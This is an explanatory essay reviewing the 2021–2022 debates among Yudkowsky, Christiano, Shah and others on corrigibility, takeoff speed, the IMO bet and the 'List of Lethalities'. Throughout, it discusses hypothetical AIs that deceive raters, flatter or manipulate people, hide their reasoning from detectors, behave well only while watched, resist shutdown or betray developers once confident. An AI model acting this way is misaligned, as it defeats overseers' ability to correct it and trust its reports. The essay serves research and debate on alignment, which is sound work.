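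Shah knew of about five contrived examples in which a system learned something other than what its feedback was meant to reward. But he thought an advanced AI would understand human concepts from its earlier training, and he asked whether it would be so shocking if gradient descent connected those concepts in the right way. He did not expect this of GPT-3, which he thought lacked the relevant concepts.

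If Shah is right, ratings of emails might go beyond patching the AI and connect its behaviour to its concept of what the user wants, which applies to nanosystems as well as emails. But an advanced AI would also have a concept of what makes users give high ratings, and in most emails the two concepts would lead to the same reply. Shah said he was optimistic mainly because he doubted that AGI has to be so coherent that corrigibility cannot work, and not really because of this argument about ratings.

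### A debate between two AIs

Shah also asked why a person could not work with one AI to supervise another, so that the supervisor would be smarter than the supervised system. He proposed training by debate. A person asks a question, two copies of the same network give answers and argue about them, and a human judge decides which answer is better. The developers reward the winner and repeat the process. They start with mathematical proofs and questions of fact, move on to questions such as whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and eventually ask what to do next to carry out a pivotal act.

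Yudkowsky imagined that the final answers would tell people to email a DNA sequence to a certain address and mix the proteins that came back by FedEx. He then imagined each AI telling the judge that the other's plan was murderous. Shah answered that if the training had generalized perfectly, there should be a large tree of arguments justifying the plan in terms people can follow.

Yudkowsky thought the scheme would fail before it got that far. He did not believe that a system trained on text, and then on people's judgments of its text, would learn to do engineering as well as a smart human before some other system ended the world. He called that other system Living Zero, a successor to MuZero that keeps learning throughout its life. He argued that human engineering ability grew out of simpler skills such as spatial reasoning and chipping handaxes, and he did not see a similar series of steps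 that gradient descent could follow through text. Shah expected that the training would eventually produce this ability, but he agreed that the crude version he had described would be too inefficient to compete.

Language models have since become very good at programming and mathematics, which counts against Yudkowsky's doubts. But their developers trained them on many tasks with answers that a computer can check, as well as on human judgments of text. In any case, the forecast was about how capable these systems would become. Now that they are capable, researchers again need to answer Yudkowsky's earlier question about what a judge should do when each AI accuses the other.

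### Why the goal would be wrong

Yudkowsky then argued that a system able to predict everything people write about science must contain something that does science, just as one that can predict text about multiplication must have learned something that multiplies. Doing science includes inventing hypotheses and adjusting them until they predict well. He thought this work is goal-directed in humans and doubted that an AI would do it in some entirely different way.

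Shah agreed that such a system would probably do this, and he did not think that training it to predict was enough to make it safe. But he pointed out that scientists try to make good predictions without taking over the world to make better ones. They use predictions to get other things they want, so he thought the danger depends on the AI's ultimate goals. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might have some unrelated goal and predict well only while it thought someone was checking. He also suggested that it might instead learn dozens of small goals that together produce good predictions, and that these might combine into a different goal as it grew more capable.

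Shah then said that when he asked why an AI would have a misaligned goal, he was often told that an AI planning powerfully toward a misaligned goal would kill people. He considered this circular, because he already agreed that a capable AI could cause a catastrophe if it wanted to. He suggested that their real disagreement might be about whether to trust arguments about an AI's internal mechanisms more than arguments about what its training selects for. Yudkowsky thought that any consistent story about mechanisms would be less optimistic than a wish list of surface properties. He compared optimists to alchemists who want a single metal that shines like gold, is as hard as steel and heals like flesh. Shah did not understand why every consistent story would be less optimistic.

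Yudkowsky was unhappy with leaving Shah's question unanswered and later added a written reply. He gave two broad kinds of reason, one being that training an AI towards a precise target produces goals that happen to match the target in the training environment, rather than making the AI pursue the target itself. He argued that this match breaks down once the AI's planning extends far beyond that environment. His example was humans, who build Moon rockets without trying to maximize their genetic fitness.

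The other kind of reason applies even if training hits its target exactly. People make predictable mistakes when they rate things, so their ratings do not show what is really good. Suppose users prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. An AI that learns to predict their ratings correctly will learn to flatter them, and collecting more ratings would not fix this. A more powerful AI would find that it could get even higher ratings by manipulating people or taking control of the rating system. Yudkowsky said that he had proposed in 2001 that an AI should learn what people really value instead, but had never found a reliable way to make it do so.

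The argument about ratings is a good reply to the charge of circularity, because it explains where a bad goal could come from without assuming one. It also describes a different failure from the Goomba patch, because the lesson was wrong from the start and carries over perfectly. The argument about mismatched goals is a weaker reply. It explains how training could produce an unintended goal, but it restates the claim that planning generalizes further than good behaviour, and its only example is human evolution.

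MIRI ended the published log with a comment Ngo wrote on 12 November. He said his own debate with Yudkowsky had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. He thought further debate would probably run into the same underlying disagreements. He suggested that people try to understand Yudkowsky's view well enough to reach its conclusions themselves and find new ways to explain them.

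### The corrigibility lists of June 2022

The argument about corrigibility resumed in June 2022. Yudkowsky had just published a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and the most popular comment on it said that many other people could have written a similar list. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he challenged readers to list principles for an AI that carries out one limited task without destroying the world. He said he had invented every such principle he knew of except quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best, and myopia, in which it ignores distant consequences.

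The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit wrote a list of fifteen suggestions in about 40 minutes. He proposed penalizing the AI for using too much computation and for changing parts of the environment that it does not know are being watched. He also suggested that smaller, faster systems could react when the AI behaved unusually. One commenter called this the best list so far. Another objected to Kulveit's suggestion that the AI should ultimately want not to exist, because a strong AI might destroy the world to prevent anyone from rebuilding the AI. According to *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, an explanation from August 2023, he wrote the list in Yudkowsky's terms and would not normally approach the problem that way.

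Wentworth listed principles under which an AI should think about and affect only a small region of space and time, reason in ways that people can understand, and use their feedback while it works. When these principles conflict, or anything else seems wrong, it should stop and report an error. He expected such a system to do nothing useful at first, but he thought people would gradually learn what they had misunderstood from the errors it reported. He was not sure that Yudkowsky's concept of corrigibility was a single coherent idea.

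Yudkowsky published his own list as part of an online novel about dath ilan, a fictional civilization that plans how it would build a limited AI in an emergency. A LessWrong user reposted it as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Its principles include the following:

- The AI's task has limits in time, space and effort. A magic broom told to fill a cauldron should not flood the workshop to become slightly more certain that the cauldron is full.
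- It looks for adequate solutions, never the best one, because extreme solutions tend to have extreme side effects.
- It avoids unnecessary effects on the world but does not try to minimize them. An AI minimizing its impact might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure that the patient died anyway.
- It lets people switch it off, and it puts off switches in the machines and plans it makes.
- It does not model other minds in detail.
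- It does not have people's true values as its goal, because a single error could reverse the goal and make it pursue whatever they want least.

The last of these is the opposite of dialing in on goodness. Some of the others would also be more than patches if developers could build them. An AI that stops searching once it finds an adequate plan chooses plans differently, whereas adding a penalty leaves the search unchanged.

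The novel also mentions a deeper principle, that an AI might understand corrigibility in general and supply the pieces its builders had left out. Christiano had hoped for something close to this in 2017, when he argued that a roughly corrigible AI would help to correct itself. In the story, experts advise against relying on this principle in an AI built in a hurry, because it is much harder to define than the rest.

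Christiano thought comparing lists would come down to taste, and that it was more useful to ask what makes a system corrigible. He imagined an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. It could tell the owner, quietly clear up the pieces, make a weak attempt to hide what happened, or buy a similar vase and lie convincingly. The owner would rate telling the truth above quietly clearing up, and a weak cover-up lower still. But the owner would rate a successful deception highest, because nothing would seem wrong.

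Christiano concluded that a range of behaviour that people rate badly separates corrigible from incorrigible behaviour. He thought this made the distinction "crisp," so that a system that already predicts human ratings well could learn it fairly quickly. This supports Shah's hope that training can pick up the right concept. The example also supports Yudkowsky's warning about ratings, because an AI able to deceive the owner would get the highest ratings by doing so. Christiano did not think developers could rely on training to keep an AI honest.

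A commenter asked whether the two kinds of behaviour would still be separate once the AI had many more options than the four in the example. Christiano admitted that he could not define a space of behaviours in which they were, and said that anyone who could would probably have solved the problem. He still thought that people rate the two kinds of behaviour highly for different reasons. He argued that people who consider corrigibility unworkable should try to show that this difference does not exist, because just listing the many ways an AI could mislead people will not persuade optimists.

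## Autumn 2021 to 2025: whether failures come early enough to learn from

Patching can work only if an AI's faults show up while people can still fix them. On 7 November 2021 Ngo remarked that whenever he thought Yudkowsky was calling something impossible, Yudkowsky said it was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added that it was hard to get right on the first try, when a failed attempt kills you. Half an hour later Shah suggested that this might be the crux and distinguished two things it could mean.

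It could mean that if people build a superintelligence they cannot control and have failed to align it, they die and get no second attempt. Shah thought this was clearly true. It could also mean that nothing people try on AIs they can control will tell them much about one they can't. Shah mostly disagreed with that, but he said it would go a long way to explain Yudkowsky's confidence if Yudkowsky believed it. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he lists three possible arguments for it:

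- Weaker AIs respond well to alignment methods only because they do not yet have the core of general intelligence.
- Weaker AIs are already misaligned, and they behave well in order to survive until they can rebel.
- AI improves so fast that people have little time to study the most capable systems that are still safe.

Yudkowsky replied that people do learn something from early failures. His example was the Dartmouth project, proposed in 1955, whose organizers hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer. They learned from its failure that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AGI in 1957.

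AI researchers then had decades to try other methods, and some worked. The comparison therefore supports pessimism about alignment only if alignment researchers will have much less time, or if lessons from weaker AIs apply poorly to stronger ones.

Christiano raised the same issue in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. He first objected that Yudkowsky often equivocates between two claims. Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he disagreed that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, he wrote, and standards for understanding an AI's internal workings that they could not yet meet. He granted that nothing forces developers to do this work, because they can probably build valuable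 products without solving alignment. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

Yudkowsky had already partly answered this charge in his Dartmouth remark, where he denied that early failures teach nothing. But to be nearly certain of disaster, he has to believe they teach too little, and the remark doesn't show that. In a comment under Christiano's essay, one reviewer traced his disagreements with Yudkowsky mainly to how fast AI will improve, whether prosaic alignment is promising, and what kinds of argument people should listen to. Another wrote that most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano's view.

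### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued in September 2021 about how fast AI would improve, starting from an essay Christiano wrote in 2018. "Takeoff" is their word for the period in which AI's effects on the world grow from modest to overwhelming. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. World output was then growing by 3–4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so in a slow takeoff people would see extraordinary changes for several years before the most extreme ones.

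A slow takeoff could still be quick by ordinary standards. In a comment on the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano imagined an economy in which AI output triples every year and adds to human output. Total output first doubles within one year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from about 1% to 100% of human output, so the total had already roughly doubled. With some growth in human output as well, this barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would be fast.

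Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could merely transform the world, and made enormous profits.

Christiano expected large jumps mainly in areas where few people had invested. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he attributed the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers. He thought even that jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expected that by the time AI became dangerous, companies would have spent trillions of dollars on research and already found the easy improvements.

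He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. At some point, AI would make the whole field progress twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If a system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month, and would have escaped control first.

### Yudkowsky's case for jumps

Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful system has precursors, but he denied that their effects are proportionate. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was already close to doing so. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He also cited the small biological difference between humans and chimpanzees.

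To illustrate self-improvement, he compared a nuclear reaction in which each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last with one in which it is 1.001 times the size. After 10,000 generations, the first has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while the second has grown about 22,000-fold. Similarly, an AI that is slightly better at improving AI could have a vastly greater effect.

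He did not expect heavy investment to prevent surprises, because inventors often succeed outside the areas that get most of the money. The Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for a tiny part of the world's spending on transport. Companies might spend a trillion dollars on AI and still overlook the design that matters.

He also did not expect dangerous AI to show up first in economic statistics. He said that people could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed years to get permission to sell it, and thought regulation would hold back AI products in the same way. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also considers world output overrated as a measure, because AI might take over before growth accelerates. If they are right, Christiano's test could classify a takeoff as fast even though researchers had spent years studying increasingly capable systems. The test measures economic change, which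 is only a rough guide to how much time people have to learn from failures.

Yudkowsky's example about concealment bears more directly on patches. In his example, an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would refrain from acting against them to avoid getting caught, but one that could hide everything would act. He expected an earlier, less capable AI to have learned to avoid some of the things its operators would object to. The operators would conclude that it was good, and if they had just trained it to stop doing those things, they would think the patch had worked.

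### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano objected that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised his opponents without making predictions of his own. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything. They discussed Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, which Christiano expected to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then to double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly in two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He might have bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast, but they could not agree on how to score the bet.

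They also considered whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before disaster. Christiano thought this very likely, and Yudkowsky agreed that AI-driven growth on that scale would look much more like Christiano's future than his own. But Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only if the world ended first. In a comment on the published log, he said the underlying difficulty was that both of them would predict the next few years by extending current trends. He saw his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly.

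Yudkowsky and Christiano continued to disagree about new results. A program called EfficientZero was reported to have learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. In a later log, Yudkowsky says that this result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 they found one question on which their probabilities differed. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. Christiano published the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*:

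| Event at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest can win gold under its time limits | 8% | at least 16% |
| An AI built before the contest can solve the hardest problem | 4% | no forecast |

The bet normally counted problem 6 as the hardest. Problem 3 replaced it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, in a comment on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

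Christiano and Yudkowsky staked their credit as forecasters, which Christiano measured in bits. One bit doubles the odds that observers give to one forecaster over the other. Yudkowsky would gain one bit from a gold medal, because he had given it a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%. Otherwise, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano later said it would be reasonable to adjust the odds by less than this, since neither had studied the question carefully.

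In July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), said the company tested its model in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Both models failed on problem 6, the hardest under his rule, so that year's contest did not contradict his 4% forecast.

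Yudkowsky won his bit, but he had considered a gold medal fairly unlikely too. One commenter on the bet had guessed 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano had said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. By his own standard, the result should have moved him noticeably towards Yudkowsky's view.

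Christiano had also warned that the bet tested little more than his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He argued that companies had invested so little in proving theorems that a surprise there would not show that progress jumps in fields with heavy investment. That argument is weaker now, because Wei says OpenAI did not use a narrow method designed for the task, and companies were investing heavily in general language models by 2025. But the medal was not a great leap. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The result shows that Christiano underestimated how far AI would get by 2025, but it is weak evidence about whether AI got there in a jump.

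### METR's measurements

Better evidence about jumps comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Beth Barnes, who took part in the 2021 discussions, co-wrote it. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is one hour if it succeeds on half of the tasks that take people an hour.

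METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. By early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised figures. METR titled its November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

METR's tasks mostly involve software. In 2021 Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and steadily improve, greatly speeding up programming before any disaster. He deserves credit for this, since Yudkowsky was prepared for almost any outcome. The trend counts less against Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden end, because he expected business as usual until then.

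In September 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is still no good choice, because equal steps on any available measure may not represent equal improvements. On METR's graph of task length, going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller gain in ability than going from ten hours to twenty. A smooth line on that graph therefore does not prove that whatever makes an AI dangerous is also growing smoothly.

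The speed of progress matters even if progress is smooth. At the early 2026 rate, by the time researchers have spent a year studying how a model fails, the newest models will be able to do tasks about ten times as long. This somewhat supports the argument about time that Shah considered in 2021, although researchers can also use the better models to work faster.

### Smooth progress and lasting fixes

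A fix that works on a weaker AI may fail on a stronger one even if ability grows smoothly. Suppose an AI would act against its developers only if they had less than a 1% chance of catching it. If each new model is four times better at hiding, so that this chance falls from 80% to 20%, 5%, 1.25% and 0.3% over five models, only the fifth acts against them. Conversely, a fix could survive a sudden jump in ability if training had connected the AI's behaviour to the right concept, as Shah hoped.

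Both men recognized that gradual progress would not guarantee safety. Yudkowsky thought everybody would die even if AI advanced through many small innovations, with dozens of companies competing. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, wrote in 2022 that there was a good chance a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup. He later raised his probability of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, though mostly for cases close to his cutoff for what counted as fast. He gave less than 10% to scenarios in which powerful AI appears almost out of nowhere.

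Christiano thought gradual progress would help. He argued that no foreseeable method of building AI requires good behaviour to carry over from low intelligence to high intelligence in one leap, because developers can keep training as intelligence increases. Each fix would then have to last only until the next round of training. This is a good answer to worries about faults that developers can see, but in the example above, they would find nothing to correct in the first four models.

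Christiano thought researchers could study this kind of deception before it became dangerous. He also expected training to weed out AIs that hid their abilities, because it rewards impressive results. Those rewards are less likely to weed out an AI that does impressive work and hides only its goals. Researchers can train a model to deceive them and then test whether their methods remove the deception, but the result is useful only if an AI that learned to deceive on its own would respond the same way.

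## June 2022: the list of lethalities and the replies to it

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which explained why he doubted that lessons from weak AIs would be enough. It gave 43 numbered arguments that AGI built by anything like current methods will kill everyone. He had tried several times to write a well-organized version, but gave up because readers have different ideas about why people would survive, and each wants a different point answered first. He instead published what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants."

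Items 1–9 are about how powerful an AI people need to align and how little time they have. Items 10–36 are technical, and items 37–43 criticize the field of AI safety. MIRI later published an edition that has a new introduction, keeps the numbering, and replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use."

Yudkowsky would accept an AI that performed a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries, because they would eventually find simple methods that work.

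Yudkowsky's example was the sigmoid, a function that most neural networks used for decades. Its slope never exceeds 1/4, so a correction passing back through ten layers of a network can shrink a millionfold. The function max(*x*, 0) has a slope of 1 for every positive *x* and largely avoids this, but researchers took decades to discover how well it worked. He expected people to make their first critical try at alignment with the equivalent of sigmoids.

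### Christiano, Shah and the DeepMind team

Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that it could plausibly become this dangerous soon, and that governments might respond unproductively even if everyone recognized the risk. He also thought that many alignment projects were making no progress on the main difficulties and that no existing plan was very likely to work without major revision.

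Shah wrote in the comments that he agreed with almost all of Christiano's claims. In August, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published anonymous opinions on Yudkowsky's list. The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2022), collected these opinions with related posts in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*. Each person rated the arguments on a scale from "agree" to "disagree." The team listed the 9 items they most agreed with, the 4 they most disagreed with and the 16 they were most divided on. The other 14 were in none of these groups. The table shows where some of the items most relevant to patches fell.

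| Item | Yudkowsky's conclusion | DeepMind team |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Somebody has to perform a pivotal act | Most disagreement |
| 13 | Many problems will not appear in weak AIs | Divided |
| 14 | Some problems appear only in dangerous situations | Most agreement |
| 15 | Fast gains may break many safeguards at once | Divided |
| 16 | Training on a goal does not install that goal | Most agreement |
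| 17 | Developers cannot reliably install or check inner properties | Divided |
| 18 | Rewards do not reliably show whether an AI is aligned | Most agreement |
| 23 | Corrigibility runs against consequentialist reasoning | Most agreement |
| 24 | Both main approaches to alignment fail, for different reasons | Most disagreement |
| 30 | People cannot check a plan powerful enough to save the world | Divided |

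These ratings overstate how much the team agreed with Yudkowsky. Its members often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it, and they later wished they had rated the argument and its implications separately. Some also rated short summaries instead of the original wording. More than a year later, Krakovna thought the overall pattern probably still held, or had shifted somewhat towards disagreement.

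### From safe training to dangerous use

Item 10 restates Yudkowsky's point to Shah that developers cannot train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then marking them as bad. They have to train it while it is too weak to kill anyone, so its good behaviour must carry over to the very different conditions of a pivotal act.

In item 11 Yudkowsky argued that developers cannot train an AI by having it practise the dangerous task itself. A million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, and people would notice long before the thousandth failed attempt to burn all the GPUs. The AI therefore has to apply its abilities far outside its training, and its alignment has to hold there too. In item 12 he added that a more intelligent AI has new options and perhaps new ways of thinking, so problems that developers removed from a weaker system "may recur after being suppressed by a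 first patch."

Christiano replied to item 12 that developers can keep training as intelligence increases. A DeepMind researcher similarly asked why anyone would rely on good behaviour carrying over when they could also train the AI in the dangerous conditions. A commenter under Christiano's essay accepted that intelligence can grow gradually, but thought the change that mattered was from cooperation to betrayal. In their view, an AI would betray people only when it was confident of winning, so developers would have no earlier betrayals to train on.

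That objection is strong if the AI is already waiting to rebel, but weaker if oversight stops it from acquiring such a goal. One of the DeepMind researchers described preventing this as a major hope.

Christiano answered item 11 separately. He expected the first AIs that transform the world to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine their abilities in large projects that would at first involve many people. No single AI would have to go straight from safe exercises to building nanotechnology. Shah thought Yudkowsky had instead meant that an AI trained on weak tasks either is too weak to build nanotechnology or has learned the general core of intelligence, in which case it will kill people once they ask it to build nanotechnology. On that reading, Christiano's answer would work only if a project could become capable of building nanotechnology without any of its AIs learning this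 core.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who favours theoretical work, reviewed Christiano's essay in December 2023 and examined the related hope that an AI would have little room to mislead people if they divided a project into small steps and checked each one separately. This works for formal proofs, in which every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, but Kosoy thought most reasoning is different. To follow a complicated informal argument, a reader may have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, which is impossible from one small piece. She added that an AI unable to fool the person checking its work might still attack the computer it runs on.

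Her objection doesn't undermine Christiano's forecast about how companies will build AI, but it means that combining small tasks does not by itself make a project safe, even if people have checked every task.

### Problems that appear late

Yudkowsky expected that a superintelligence would change its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. In item 13 he guessed, for lack of better information, that about half of the other alignment problems would appear before this one. If that guess is right, the other half will appear only after AIs have begun to deceive people.

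He agreed that researchers could cause the later problems early and study them. But he said they would have to foresee every dangerous one, reproduce them all, and find solutions that also worked outside the laboratory. With ten such problems and an independent 90% chance of success on each, researchers would succeed on all ten only about 35% of the time.

Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance, and that it hardly matters how many other problems deception hides. If they fail to solve deception, everyone dies whatever the other problems are, and if they solve it, they can then study the rest. Suppose they have a 40% chance of solving deception and, once they have, a 70% chance of solving everything else. Their overall chance is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, and the fact that deception would have hidden the other problems doesn't lower it further.

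This is a good answer to the argument from the number of problems, provided that an honest AI reveals the remaining ones in time. But in his next item, Yudkowsky argued that an AI first seriously considers killing and replacing its programmers when it believes it can succeed, which is also when a mistake is fatal. Even an honest AI might not reveal this problem beforehand, because it may not know what it would do with an option it has never had.

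Researchers can create a toy version of a situation in which an AI could rebel and train the AI not to. In item 14 of his list, Yudkowsky expected this training to produce "not-particularly-coherent local patches to thought processes," which would almost certainly break in a superintelligence. The DeepMind team mostly agreed with the item, but one member called it "misleadingly true" because researchers can create similar situations before the first critical try. Yudkowsky had already granted this, but he doubted that training in those situations would have a lasting effect. The team's comments on the item don't address that doubt.

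In item 15 he argued that abilities may increase quickly, and that many of the conditions that alignment depends on may then fail at about the same time. For example, developers might rely on an AI being unable to recognize a test, hide its reasoning or copy itself to another computer. If it gained these abilities years apart, developers could take each failure as a warning while the other safeguards still held, but they might have no time to respond if it gained them all within a month. One of the DeepMind researchers mostly agreed but noted that fast progress can happen without a sudden jump.

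Christiano again argued that AIs would get better at improving themselves only gradually, without crossing a critical threshold. Kosoy tested this with a model of growth that Christiano himself had favoured:

dx/dt = x²

Here *x* is the level of AI and *t* is time. The higher the level, the faster it rises. The solution x = 1/(T − t) grows without limit as *t* approaches *T*. Kosoy suggested that AI might follow one such curve while it helps with ordinary research, then switch to another when someone builds an AI designed for self-improvement.

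As an example, the ordinary curve could be 1/(10 − *t*), with *t* in years, and the new one 0.2/(6 − *t*). The new method starts out worse, but both curves reach 0.2 in year 5. Progress then becomes five times as fast, without a jump in level, and the level grows without limit as year 6 approaches instead of year 10. Smooth progress can therefore include the kind of fast gain that worried Yudkowsky. The model cannot show that a method with such a curve exists, and Kosoy's reasons for expecting one come from her own theoretical work.

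### What training puts into an AI

In item 16, Yudkowsky argued that even training an AI on a precise target does not give it an internal goal that matches the target and persists in new conditions. He cited human evolution as evidence. He concluded that many alignment proposals fail because they assume that training an AI hard on a simple goal makes the AI adopt that goal.

He thought developers could not easily detect this failure. They train on an AI's outward behaviour, which a system might produce to deceive them, and they have no general way to install an inner property or check that it is there (item 17). Reward is also an unreliable guide, because an AI can obtain it by deceiving or replacing the people who give it (item 18).

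Christiano had listed much of this among his agreements. He wrote that training an AI to maximize a reward does not generally make it want that reward. A very capable AI might behave well during training, whatever it wanted, because doing so would preserve its influence. He also thought an AI would more reliably learn to predict the consequences of its actions than to be nice. Shah was less sure of that and wanted to know how developers had trained the system.

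One of the DeepMind researchers thought item 16 was more false than true as stated, because training an AI on most goals makes it pursue them more. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he was claiming that the match between the goal used in training and the goal the AI pursues is too poor to survive a large change in conditions. The researchers disagreed about item 17 partly because two of them thought tools for reading an AI's internal workings could solve the problem.

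Yudkowsky was pessimistic about those tools. In item 27 he pointed out that training an AI until a detector finds no harmful thoughts rewards it partly for having better thoughts and partly for having harmful ones that are harder to detect. The AI could therefore pass the detector while still having harmful thoughts. One of the DeepMind researchers called this an important warning. Another objected that Yudkowsky wrote as if training would certainly produce a deceptive AI, when nobody knew whether it would.

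In item 19, Yudkowsky argued that developers know how to train an AI on its sensor readings, but not how to make it care about particular things in the world behind those readings. For example, a webcam can show a happy scene while people outside the picture are in danger.

Turner answered that people reliably come to care about dogs and family members, not just their own sensations, even though genes supply only fairly crude rewards. He concluded that some mechanism must solve this problem, and he thought he had a good idea of what it was. Another commenter replied that this shows a mind can come to care about outside things, but not how developers could choose which things. Turner's example is good evidence that the problem can be solved, but to align an AI with this mechanism, developers would also need to be able to choose what the AI cares about.

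In item 20 Yudkowsky repeated his argument from 2021 that an AI trained on human ratings will learn the raters' predictable mistakes. Christiano agreed that probably no one could build a reward that would be safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximize. He had more hope for a reward that becomes smarter as the AI does. One of the DeepMind researchers likewise hoped for an overseer smarter than the AI, whose mistakes the AI could not easily exploit.

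Christiano also described a harder version of the problem, one of ten difficulties he listed from an ARC report about getting AIs to reveal what they know. In this version, people make no mistakes in the training examples. But an AI that understands the world still has a model of how people judge things, and it may use this model to predict their answers. It would then give wrong answers to later questions that people would get wrong.

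### Corrigibility and consequentialist reasoning

Item 23 returns to the shutdown problem. Yudkowsky argued that corrigibility runs against consequentialist reasoning, because an AI cannot fetch coffee, or do almost anything else, once it is switched off. He again cited MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that lets people shut it down, and he warned that many arguments for resisting correction might appear only once an AI was highly intelligent.

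In item 24 he distinguished two approaches to alignment. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and can therefore safely ignore them. He thought those values were too complicated to teach on the first try. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which accepts correction even though it does not share people's values. He compared this to taking an AI that has learned arithmetic and training it to make one exception, in this case that 222 + 222 = 555. He had made a similar comparison in 2018. He thought people underestimated the difficulty because they switched between the two approaches.

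Christiano replied that MIRI's failure was little evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. Society had put very little effort into alignment, and he thought MIRI would also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. Kosoy largely accepted the criticism and expected her own research to solve some problems that MIRI had failed to solve, but she was pessimistic about writing corrigibility down mathematically.

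The DeepMind team agreed with item 23 but was much more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Two members thought developers might not have to build a purely consequentialist AI, which would allow for corrigibility. The team also said its work aimed at corrigible systems and doubted that many researchers were confusing the two approaches.

Researchers with ties to MIRI still disagree about whether to aim for corrigibility. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms argues that making corrigibility an AI's only goal is the most plausible way to build superintelligence without losing control. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that this would make a superintelligence behave better on an early enough attempt.

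### Pivotal acts and help from AI

In items 4–7 Yudkowsky repeated his argument that a weak, safe AI would not protect anyone. He now expected five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He believed that any AI strong enough to help stop them would also be strong enough to be dangerous.

Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thought aligned AIs could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as helping with alignment research, producing convincing demonstrations of the risk, and taking up the opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow quickly. He added that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also impose a new world order, and that governments would see it as a threat to their existence.

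A commenter doubted that people would let aligned AIs use enough of those opportunities. People might not trust an AI to secure their nuclear weapons, or might refuse to release defensive nanomachines that harmed wildlife and crossed borders, while a hostile AI would not be held back by these concerns. The DeepMind team agreed that the period of greatest risk has to end, but most members did not think this required one decisive act by a small group. One member suggested that limited AI could help people cooperate.

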